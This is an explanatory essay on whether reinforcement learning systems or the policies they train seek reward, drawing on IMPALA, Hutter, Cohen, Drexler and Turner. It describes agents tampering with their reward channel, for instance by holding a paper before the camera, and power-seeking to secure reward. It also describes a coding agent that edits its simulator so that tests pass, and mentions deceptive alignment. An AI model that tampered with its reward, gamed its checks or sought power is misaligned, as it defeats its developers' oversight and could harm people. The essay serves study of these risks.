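# Do reinforcement learning systems, or the agents they train, aim to maximise reward?

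## Rewards, policies, training systems and developers

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. A program acts, an automatic process turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, chess and video games or control robots and, more recently, to improve language models at mathematics and coding. Textbooks and papers usually describe the trained program as an agent that maximises reward.

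That description conflates three things: the developers, who set up the training; the training system, which runs programs, scores them and changes them; and the policy, which is the trained program. Researchers disagree about which of these, if any, aims at reward, and about whether any of them has a utility function in the economist's sense. The answer matters in practice because a system that acts to get reward would have a motive to tamper with whatever assigns it, while a system that reward merely shaped during training might not.

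### One network, 57 games

In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind trained a single neural network to play 57 Atari video games. Most of the field's vocabulary applies to this example.

The environment is a game running in an emulator. The policy is the network, a function that takes in the four most recent screen images and gives out a probability for each of 18 joystick actions. The system draws an action from those probabilities and the emulator advances the game, which produces a new image and a reward, here a change in the game's score. Then the cycle repeats. One run of it, typically a single play of the game, is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Developers often discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

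G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ a number a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value Espeholt and colleagues used on another set of tasks, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

Learning happens in a separate component, which Espeholt and colleagues call the learner. Many copies of the policy, called "actors", play at the same time, with a fixed number assigned to each game. Each actor fetches the latest network parameters, plays for a short stretch, and sends the learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards. The learner groups these records into batches, uses them to update the parameters, and makes the new version available to the actors.

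The network gets no label for the game it is playing, only the picture. A lecture from a Stanford course, *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describes a more common arrangement, in which each task has its own states, actions, dynamics and reward function, and the policy receives a task identifier, such as an index number or a sentence, along with the state. The identifier specifies the task without giving the policy the reward function, although it comes close to doing so when the task is to reach a particular state and the identifier is that state.

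### Who does what

The developers in this example are the twelve people who wrote *IMPALA*. They chose the games, the network design, the amount of play (200 million frames per game, 11.4 billion in all) and the measure of success, a human-normalised score on which 0% means random play and 100% means the level of a human reference player. The network's median score over the 57 games was 59.7%, but its mean was 176.9% because it scored very high on a few games. Any judgement of how good this policy is therefore depends on a measure that people chose. *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses one small network for three Atari games, instead ranks policies by the plain sum of their returns.

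Developers also decide what the reward is. Many of them "clip" Atari rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever the game itself awards. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out that this changes the objective. Where rewards are never negative, the algorithm optimises how often rewards arrive rather than their total. The *IMPALA* system reached 59.7% with clipping but only 0.3% when trained on the games' own scores. Their own variant, which rescales each game's contribution to the updates, got above 100% either way. Researchers clipped rewards because it made training work, not because they had changed their minds about what good play is.

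This kind of tinkering is normal. Brad Knox, a computer scientist who studies how people write reward functions, describes the usual routine in a set of slides. Developers draft a reward, train a policy on it, look at how the policy behaves, and revise the reward if they dislike what they see. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

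The training system is everything that runs once the developers start training: emulators, actors, the learner and, in this case, an automated search that trained 24 copies in parallel and adjusted settings such as the learning rate as they trained. The policy is just the network, which only maps images to action probabilities. Whether the three levels share an aim is disputed. Eric Drexler, for example, argues that they do not.

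Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which the technical literature uses for the training system and the policy together. Hessel and colleagues, for example, follow standard usage when they write that "the agent's objective is to find a policy" with high values. An agent that searches for a policy in this sense cannot be the policy itself. Below, "agent" means a policy acting in an environment, and "training system" means what searches for the policy.

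### One step of the policy gradient

The learner in *IMPALA* belongs to a family of methods called policy gradients. Their basic update is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, R is the reward or return that followed the action, and α is a step size that the developers set. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The reward multiplies this gradient, so a large reward moves the parameters far in that direction, a zero reward leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

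In a minimal example, a policy picks A or B, and its single parameter θ is the log-odds of A, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two choices are equally likely. The policy samples A, and the training system assigns a reward of 1. The gradient of log P(A) is 1 − P(A), which is 0.5. With a step size of 1, θ goes from 0 to 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and P(A) rises to about 0.62. If the policy samples A again and the reward is again 1, the gradient is about 0.38, so θ rises to about 0.88 and P(A) to about 0.71. If the policy had sampled B first, with the same reward, θ would have fallen to −0.5 and P(A) to about 0.38.

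People call this procedure reward maximisation because its updates, though individually noisy, increase expected reward on average. Suppose A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The expected reward is then P(A), and its slope with respect to θ is P(A) × (1 − P(A)), or 0.25 at the start. The average update at the start is also 0.25, because half the time the policy draws A and θ moves by 0.5, and half the time it draws B and θ doesn't change. Working systems depart from the basic rule in several ways, most often by subtracting a baseline from R, so that the update depends on how much better an action did than expected, a difference called the advantage.

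The learner uses the reward of 1 as a multiplier when it updates θ, but the policy does not receive the reward as an input. The Atari network also receives no rewards, since its only inputs are four images. If someone deleted the reward code after training, the network would still produce the same action probabilities for the same images.

Some architectures do feed the previous step's reward back into the network, and Hessel and colleagues mention early rewards in an episode as one possible clue to which game is being played. Many Atari games also display the running score, which a network could in principle read, although the three-game network in *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* received images with the top and bottom rows cut off. Systems of this type also train a second output alongside the policy, a "value" estimate that predicts the return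 from the current state. In Hessel and colleagues' design, this output shares most of the network with the policy, so the trained parameters do contain information about future reward. But the learner uses the estimate only to steady its updates, and the choice of action does not depend on it.

The loop applies to language models with little change. The prompt replaces the game screen, and the written answer replaces the joystick move. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes several answers to one question, an automatic verifier checks each answer and assigns it a reward, and the update depends on how the answers scored relative to one another. Here too, the reward is used to compute the update. But unlike the Atari network, a language model has read a great deal of text, including some about how people train language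 models, so it may have beliefs about a reward that it never receives as an input.

### Reward and utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value represents consistent preferences. Consistency requires, among other things, that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Because expected value takes probabilities into account, the numbers also determine how large a risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for a given chance of a good one. CeSIA's *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes a reward function, which guides learning, from a utility function, which expresses preferences and allows trade-offs between states of the world.

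Knox treats the return, not the reward for a single step, as reinforcement learning's counterpart of utility. A rule for computing returns ranks whole courses of events, and also gambles over them. In Knox's example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These returns seem to put the three outcomes in the right order, but a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Most people would much rather leave the car parked. With these returns, a policy that maximised expected return would drive whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six.

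Rewards also differ from utilities. Adding the same constant to every outcome's utility changes no preference, but adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best if some episodes last longer than others. Knox uses a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, so the best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so without discounting the best policy is never to leave.

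The more basic difference is that preferences belong to somebody. A reward function defines an ordering, but that does not make the ordering anyone's preference, and it may not even match the developer's. Knox checked nine published reward functions for autonomous driving and found that seven gave a higher return to a car that drives well and crashes halfway than to one that stays safely parked. Presumably none of the researchers involved wanted that. Whether a policy or a developer has a utility function therefore depends on what the policy or the developer would choose, not on the reward function.

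### Three meanings of "has a reward-maximising objective"

Someone who says that a policy has the objective of maximising reward may mean that it scores highly, which is a fact about its behaviour, or that training selected it for scoring highly, which is a fact about its history. Or they may be making the much stronger claim that the policy represents reward, or the process that assigns it, and acts as it does in order to score. This last property, usually called reward-seeking, concerns how the policy works internally.

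None of the three guarantees the others. Training that selects for a higher score can fail to produce one. The *IMPALA* network trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* as it did on every other game, but averaged 0, probably because it found rewards so rarely that there was hardly anything to reinforce. Accuracy can also rise in training that doesn't select for it. Mao and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, with random rewards that didn't depend on whether the answer was right. One version began at 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems and gained 4.5 percentage points on average over 16 runs with one set of answers, and 13.7 points with another. The best single run reached 80%, but picking the best of 16 is itself a selection for accuracy, so the averages are fairer figures. Mao and colleagues suggest that the prompt already brought out useful behaviour and that some of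 the random updates happened to strengthen it.

Reward-seeking is the hardest of the three to establish, because two policies can play identically even if only one of them seeks reward. Suppose two *Pong* players are equally good. One moves the paddle by reflex to wherever the ball is heading. The other has a model of what the training system counts as a point, and moves the paddle in order to get points. Training may have selected both in the same way. Their behaviour would differ if they learned that the training system will now reward missing the ball. The first would keep hitting the ball until enough updates had changed its reflexes, while the second could start missing at once. A policy might seek reward even if the reward is not among its inputs, much as people work for a bonus they have not yet seen, but it would need enough knowledge of its own training. That is far-fetched for the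 Atari network but an open question for a language model.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about the training system or its developers. The training system performs the selection, and its updates at least roughly increase expected return, so "maximises reward" is a fair mathematical description of what it does. But an ordinary training system only does arithmetic on the rewards it receives. It has no representation of where they come from and no way to act on their source. Developers do represent the reward, since they wrote it, and they act on beliefs about it every day, but they seldom want high reward for its own sake. If a driving policy scores well but drives badly, for example, they rewrite the reward.

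## The view that reinforcement learners seek reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal. Their definition describes a single learner and does not distinguish a policy from the system that trains it. Researchers who expect advanced systems to seek reward mostly reason from this picture. Some accept that it fits narrow game-playing programs badly but think it will fit better as systems become more capable.

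### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

In 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the learner receives. This proposal, known as the reward hypothesis, is a claim about how to express goals. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) restate it as the claim that for any task in any environment, some reward function captures the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. But even if every goal met them, this would show only that developers could write any goal down as a reward. A policy trained on that reward might pursue the goal, the reward, or neither.

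David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that every ability people associate with intelligence serves to maximise an agent's reward. On this view, an agent that has to get reward in a rich enough world will need perception, knowledge and social skill to do it, so researchers need no separate objective for each. Sutton narrowed the claim in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), saying that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to supply the solution. The learner still has to build a model of the world, and it does so because it needs one to get the reward.

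TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and said its proponents offered assertions instead of specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or social intelligence, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to the reliance on a single number to represent reward. The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, since one can describe almost any competent behaviour as earning some reward.

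This dispute hardly affects the question of what policies aim at, though. *Reward is enough* could be right even if no trained policy represented reward. If selection for high reward produced a policy that could talk, plan and cooperate, reward would have been enough to produce those abilities, whatever the policy pursued. Showing that such a policy seeks reward would take a further argument.

### Ideal agents and the reward channel

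That argument comes from the theory of ideal agents, which Marcus Hutter did much to develop. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe an agent that takes an action at each step and receives a "percept", made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent remembers its whole history. It also holds a set of hypotheses about how the environment turns actions into percepts, gives each hypothesis a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. It then follows the policy π with the highest value:

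V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | the agent follows π ]

The expectation is based on the agent's own probabilities. Hutter's best-known agent of this type, AIXI, includes every computable environment among its hypotheses. No computer could run it in full, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour.

Such an agent has a utility function in the full sense, because the discounted sum of rewards ranks every possible history and the agent chooses by its expected value. But the sum depends only on the rewards received, regardless of how they came about. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.7 at every step, but the agent could instead spend 20 steps getting nothing while it rewires the reward channel to deliver 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 0.7 / 0.01 = 70 and tampering is worth 0.99²⁰ / 0.01, or about 82. The agent therefore tampers, without being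 mistaken about what its developers wanted. With γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 7 and tampering only about 1.2, so the result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks.

Everitt and Hutter don't claim that existing systems work like this. They warn that a neural network's updates fall short of Bayesian ones, and that many practical agents are "model-free", meaning they learn estimates of how much reward each action will bring without an explicit model of the environment to plan with. They study the ideal because any intelligent agent has an incentive to approximate it more closely, so agents may converge on it as they improve.

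Tampering does not follow from every version of the ideal, either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study when an agent has tampering as an instrumental goal, one it pursues as a means to other goals. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a related post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes one way to remove that goal, which is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function instead of whichever function will be in force later. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always returns 1 then looks worthless, because the current function gives no credit for the rewritten score. However, this does not stop the agent from giving the function false inputs, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera that feeds it.

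### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made the most explicit case that advanced agents would tamper with their reward in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

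He starts by giving the developers an unrealistic advantage, a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the problem of a badly written reward. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, while on the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera records.

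Cohen first assumes that a very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few plays of each game what might score, check its guesses, and then use what it has learned. A policy that has to take on new tasks as they come up probably needs these abilities, though a policy for one fixed game could manage without them.

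The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information. For illustration, suppose that honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, controlling the signal yields 1, and running a test means giving up one step's reward. An agent that assigns the proximal model a 10% probability expects a test to add 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to its reward in every later step, so without discounting it expects to recover the lost 0.7 within 24 steps. If the probability were one in a billion, this would take more than two billion steps.

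This is why Cohen also has to assume that the agent does not find the distal model vastly more plausible from the outset. He thinks this assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the theory that a computer on Earth is evaluating a simulated chess game, and a rational planner would never make a move to test that theory. But the proximal model adds little complexity for an agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers, cameras and people.

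The fourth assumption is that the agent would also lose little reward by experimenting. If so, it will run an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which shows that the distal model is false, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a version in which the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over a camera that detects smiles.

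An interviewer suggested that developers could do the paper trick themselves a few times during training. Cohen replied that they would need some way, such as a button, to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. The agent could then adopt a longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough interventions like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he wanted people to study whether that could work.

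Cohen's last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe. The first is that the agent's possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents in any game it can win. A small hack would not be enough, since people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent can also always make its reward slightly more secure. For example, if defences against a comet raise the chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent builds them, using energy that people need to grow food. In an essay on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

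The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and Cohen acknowledges cases where they fail. One is a pessimistic agent he designed, which judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible and so avoids doing anything radically new. But the argument lacks evidence that training produces the kind of agent it requires. Cohen supports that step mostly by asking whether a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

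### Maximising a proxy

Recent theory still builds the maximiser in by definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer whose true preferences over outcomes are r\*, and an agent that has only an approximation, the proxy reward r̂. Their agent knows the environment ρ\* and executes

π̂ = argmax over π of Σₒ ρ\*(o | π) r̂(o)

or, in words, whichever policy gives the highest expected proxy reward. "Consequentialist" here means that the reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about.

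Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A developer could patch either trick after seeing it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to exclude in advance, and they prove a lower bound on how much information about r\* a safe proxy must contain:

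information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is a statistical distance between the level of performance that counts as safe and a baseline. The baseline is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. If the safe level is 0.5, the baseline 0.01 and p one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think that realistic figures are far larger. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones proved unattainable. The theorem's significance therefore depends on these estimates, and on the simplifying assumption that the value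 of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. A second theorem covers agents that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them.

The danger in this model comes from how well the agent maximises. A third theorem shows that if a penalty keeps the agent close to harmless, uninformed behaviour, some proxy with very little information can still improve on that behaviour. Much therefore depends on whether real policies strongly maximise anything, which Marklund and colleagues do not settle. They say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they concede that a system which developers train, freeze and deploy is not explicitly optimising such an objective. It might behave as if it were, and they leave the conditions for that to future work.

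### What a policy would need to fit the ideal

To behave like Hutter's or Cohen's agent, a policy would have to plan over long periods, model the process that produces its reward, care about the output of that process, and keep learning from rewards while it acts. Critics reject different parts of this.

Long-range planning is the part developers control most directly. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that he could hardly imagine an agent taking over the world if it cared only about rewards in the next hour, though he added that it might break the clock that marks the hour. Eric Drexler objects to treating the developers, the training system and the policy as a single planner with a single aim.

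Alex Turner, whose best-known essay on the subject argues that reward is not the optimisation target, denies that a policy comes to care about reward merely because reward shaped it. Cohen replies that the disagreement is partly verbal. He thinks that saying a chess program "believes reward comes from winning" and saying that it just wants to win describe the same program. But this makes reward-seeking trivial, since any policy with a goal then counts as a reward maximiser with some fixed belief about where reward comes from, and only a policy that is open to the proximal model would ever tamper. The two sides disagree about how firmly training fixes that belief. *Reward Function Design* gives a reason to expect that a planner's choices can fail to maximise reward. In many systems the planner judges its plans with a learned value function, which approximates the reward in familiar situations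 and can diverge from it in new ones. In a talk, de Font Reaulx similarly treats reward signals as information about what is valuable to an agent, not as the thing it values.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's view, since natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced people who mostly don't aim at it. He replies that evolution is slow and works only on what has actually happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training system with a model of the world could simulate such new situations and correct the policy before they occurred. This is a prediction about future training methods, which researchers can test as those methods appear.

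The argument is hardest to apply to today's systems because it requires continued learning. The paper-and-camera test works only if the agent observes the resulting reward, and a frozen policy like the Atari network observes none. Cohen expects such policies to be of limited use, because hard tasks require an agent to learn what it is supposed to achieve while it is acting. It would have to learn this from something it can observe, such as a game score or a user who says "perfect, that's great", and it would then have a motive to control that observation. That risk is real, but the observation need not be the reward. A chatbot that schemes to hear praise after training has ended is pursuing something that accompanied reward during training. This is goal misgeneralisation unless the chatbot also represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader will score.

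## Drexler's view that developers, training systems and agents have separate aims

Cohen's imagined agent acts, observes its own reward and learns from it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people don't build AI this way. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that advanced AI will consist of many services with limited tasks instead of one all-purpose agent. In Section 18, Drexler applies this idea to reinforcement learning and claims that developers, training systems and trained agents each have their own purpose. Some of his arguments depend only on what the words mean, but others rely on how researchers worked in 2019, so later changes in practice could overturn them.

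### Training systems hand out rewards

Drexler points out that a training system's actions, such as running and updating agents, are not actions in the agents' environment, and that a reward to an agent is not a reward to the system that assigns it. He regards running agents that collect rewards as a cost of training. Suppose two training systems produce equally good Atari players, but one needs ten times as many games to do it. Its agents probably collect far more points along the way, so a training system that aimed to maximise points would do better to learn slowly. Yet any developer would choose the other system because it uses less computing time.

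By definition, a training system doesn't receive the rewards it assigns, even though its updates tend to increase expected reward. The claim about cost is empirical, and it holds when developers train a policy first and use it afterwards. It fails for a system that learns while trading with real money, because the owner also wants the profits it makes while learning. If most AI systems came to learn while in use, Drexler's description would no longer fit ordinary practice.

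Drexler adds that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent. Researchers had used it to train attention mechanisms in vision networks, to direct how a network uses its memory, and to design the architecture of other networks. An architecture has no aims, and one such example is enough to prove the point. Later evidence therefore can't refute it, though it may become less relevant as developers apply reinforcement learning to language models that act as agents.

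One of Drexler's examples, work on meta-learning, counts against his view. In that work, reinforcement learning produces a new learning algorithm. The trained networks take in their recent rewards and adjust their behaviour as they run, which makes them better candidates for reward-seeking than the Atari network.

### Rewards as training signals

If rewards were utilities, developers could add them up across tasks, and a hundred points in one game would be worth a hundred in any other. According to Drexler, researchers who trained agents on several Atari games couldn't do this, and had to keep adjusting the rewards so that the agents learned from every game. His report has a blank placeholder for the citation, but the description fits the rescaling method of Hessel and colleagues. He also mentions reward shaping, in which developers add rewards that steer an agent towards a goal. For instance,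 they might reward a robot for moving its hand closer to a cup, although nobody values having the hand there for its own sake.

How well a training system could learn from unadjusted scores is an empirical question, and a method that did so reliably across very different games would weaken Drexler's case. The distinction between shaping rewards and the developer's goal is conceptual. Both points concern how developers treat rewards, so Drexler's conclusion that rewards are not "sources of value" for agents needs a separate argument.

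In a footnote to his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler writes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is right when each game is a separate episode. Running more games doesn't raise the policy's return in any of them, so training doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek out more games. But if the policy could start another game within the same episode, and both games counted towards its return, training would favour starting one.

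### Experience from many copies

In section 16 of his report, Drexler contrasts self-driving cars with the way people often picture a learner, as an individual that improves through its own successes and mistakes. The cars contribute records of their driving to a central development process and get better software in return. N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would take. If developers promptly correct each new kind of error, any particular car has at most about a 1/N chance of encountering it. Tesla was then making roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, so for one year's cars the chance would be about one in 100,000.

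Section 18 applies this to reward. In the *IMPALA* system, an actor that loses every game still gets parameters that reflect other actors' wins, so it doesn't learn from "its own" reward. Some of the pooled experience may also be off-policy, meaning that something other than the current policy chose the actions, such as an older version of the network or a rule that occasionally tries a random move. An actor can lose points through a random move that gives the learner useful information, so it would be odd to describe that actor as maximising its reward.

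Pooling describes how training is done in practice. Language models are trained this way too, since the update from one answer depends on the scores of the other answers in its group. A deployed agent that changed its own parameters in response to its own experience would be a counterexample.

Pooling's implications for motives are less clear. The copies run the same network, apart from a few updates, so if one tends to act on beliefs about reward, the others do too. The learner strengthens whatever raised reward, regardless of which copy earned it. Pooling can also speed up the discovery of tricks. If some way of faking a high score turns up once in a million episodes, a thousand copies would need only about a thousand episodes each to find it, and the next updates could spread it to all of them.

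### Algorithms and approval

Drexler's final argument is about the algorithms that train agents. He notes that reinforcement learning algorithms improved through research, not because anyone rewarded them. If one still insists on treating them as agents, they compete for developers' approval. Developers consider an algorithm's novelty and promise as well as its current performance when deciding whether to keep, modify, discard or publish it.

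Drexler is using a metaphor from evolution, and doesn't suggest that algorithms try to please anyone. The empirical claim is that people use more than a score to make these decisions. Automation could change that, because a search program that keeps whichever settings score highest, as the one in *IMPALA* did for learning rates, replaces some of the developers' judgement with a number. Drexler expected more and more AI research to be automated.

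### What the separation leaves open

Suppose a company pays its sales staff a bonus for each sale. Its training department hands out the bonuses and counts them as a cost. The department sets different rates for different products, collects what the staff have learned into one manual, and survives only as long as the directors approve of it. Almost everything Drexler says about training systems is true of this department, but the sales staff might still care only about their bonuses. They might also care mainly about their customers, and the only way to find out is to study the staff themselves.

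Drexler shows that we cannot infer that an agent wants reward just because its training system maximises reward, but the agent might still want it. In the title of section 18, he claims only that reinforcement learning systems "are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents", and his arguments support that. They do not establish his further statement that rewards are not sources of value for agents.

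Drexler accepts that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of utility-maximising ones, and that it can be useful to drop the distinctions between levels and study systems that do seek reward. He also accepts that developers can merge the levels. His example is a system driven by reinforcement learning, with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring the price down. If it also kept learning while in use, training and use would be a single process, and developers would have no natural point at which to inspect the system before release. He had raised the same worry in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describing reinforcement learning as a development technique that could cause real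 trouble if someone turned it loose.

### Broad competence from separate components

In Section 17 of the report, Drexler expected broadly capable AI to consist of components with different skills. If he is right, an all-purpose reward-seeker is less likely. End-to-end training, in which one network learns a whole task directly from reward, had worked well for games and locomotion. But researchers struggled to transfer skills even between similar games, and Drexler asked what inputs, outputs and objectives would let a single network learn conversation, driving and AI research efficiently. In the 2018 talk, he said that training one system on everything in the world with some objective function was not "a coherent idea", and wondered what reward function could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots.

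Drexler also thought that building systems from separate components would make them more reliable. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely on roads, so a network that learned only from driving might never learn to expect a child to run after a ball. A car that could draw on a separate, general model of human behaviour would be better prepared.

Later evidence bears more directly on this claim than on Drexler's others. Developers have since produced single language models that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models show how one system can have broad functions, although he thought their practical uses remained specialised. His doubts that reinforcement learning would produce this breadth have held up better, since the models acquired much of their breadth by predicting text before any reinforcement learning began.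 In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his recent essays, he emphasises compound systems, which combine several models with other software, and says they have become dominant.

Drexler could be wrong about components and still be right about reward, because a component with a narrow job could seek reward and a single network with very broad abilities might not.

### Later essays and replies

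The 2019 report contains little about how training affects the agent itself. Drexler discusses this in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, starting from the principle that what a process selects for determines what exists. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so every other trait had to be compatible with staying alive. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for task performance, not for the model's own persistence. He therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when asked, without an animal's underlying drives. More worrying goals can still arise, for example when a system is trained by reinforcement learning in an environment, or when a language model imitates the goal-directed people in its training text. He calls this "contingent agency", because it depends on conditions that developers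 can change.

This is a good argument against expecting a built-in will to survive, but a weak one against expecting reward-seeking. Training selects for scoring well, even if it may not select for persistence, and a policy that knew what scores well and acted on it could score very well. Drexler's own principle therefore implies that reward-seeking is a trait to look out for. He comes close to saying this when he compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, and warns of systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want. But habits that training reinforced could produce the same behaviour, and he offers no way to distinguish them from reward-seeking.

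In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version he says explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He also argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only to show that some designs remain steerable. That is reasonable when the question is whether safe designs exist, but it doesn't help determine what a particular training run has produced.

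In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler admits that the essay's original title "drops important qualifiers" and lists reward hacking and deceptive alignment among the real risks. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training to protect some other aim. A model could hardly do that without representing its own training, so Drexler's considered position must allow for agents that act on beliefs about how they are scored.

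Some of Drexler's supporters go further than he does. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, cites him while arguing that current systems want nothing beyond what people programmed into them. But developers don't write a trained network's goals into its code, and what it learned may differ from what they intended.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, as its title states. One participant agrees that language models don't seem to have preferences about their training objective, or preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or surrounding software tries to produce them. The participant doesn't see this as a problem for the thesis. Drexler's answer to this kind of worry is that organisations already carry out long projects by dividing them into bounded assignments, each with its own budget and review.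 That answer depends on developers dividing the work, and is weaker if they give a single agent a project lasting months.

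## Turner's view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

Drexler says little about what training does to the policy itself. Alex Turner, who did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, addresses this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward changes how a policy makes decisions, and that the resulting policy will usually have a goal other than reward.

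Turner defines a "reward optimiser" by its choices, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A person like this would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza than the pizza. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally. It also excludes some reward-seekers, such as a policy that works out what its grader will accept only because high scores help it reach some other goal. Turner's claim is therefore narrower than a denial of reward-seeking. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive.

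### Reward as an update

Turner imagines a robot in training whose developer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to the press, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward".

Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to do so again. That wouldn't help a robot that cares about tidying, and it has a reason to avoid the button, because if it came to care about the button, it would put away less rubbish. Turner thinks most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

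The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner corrected this, because updates can also create new computations. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which is closer to what the policy-gradient formula does.

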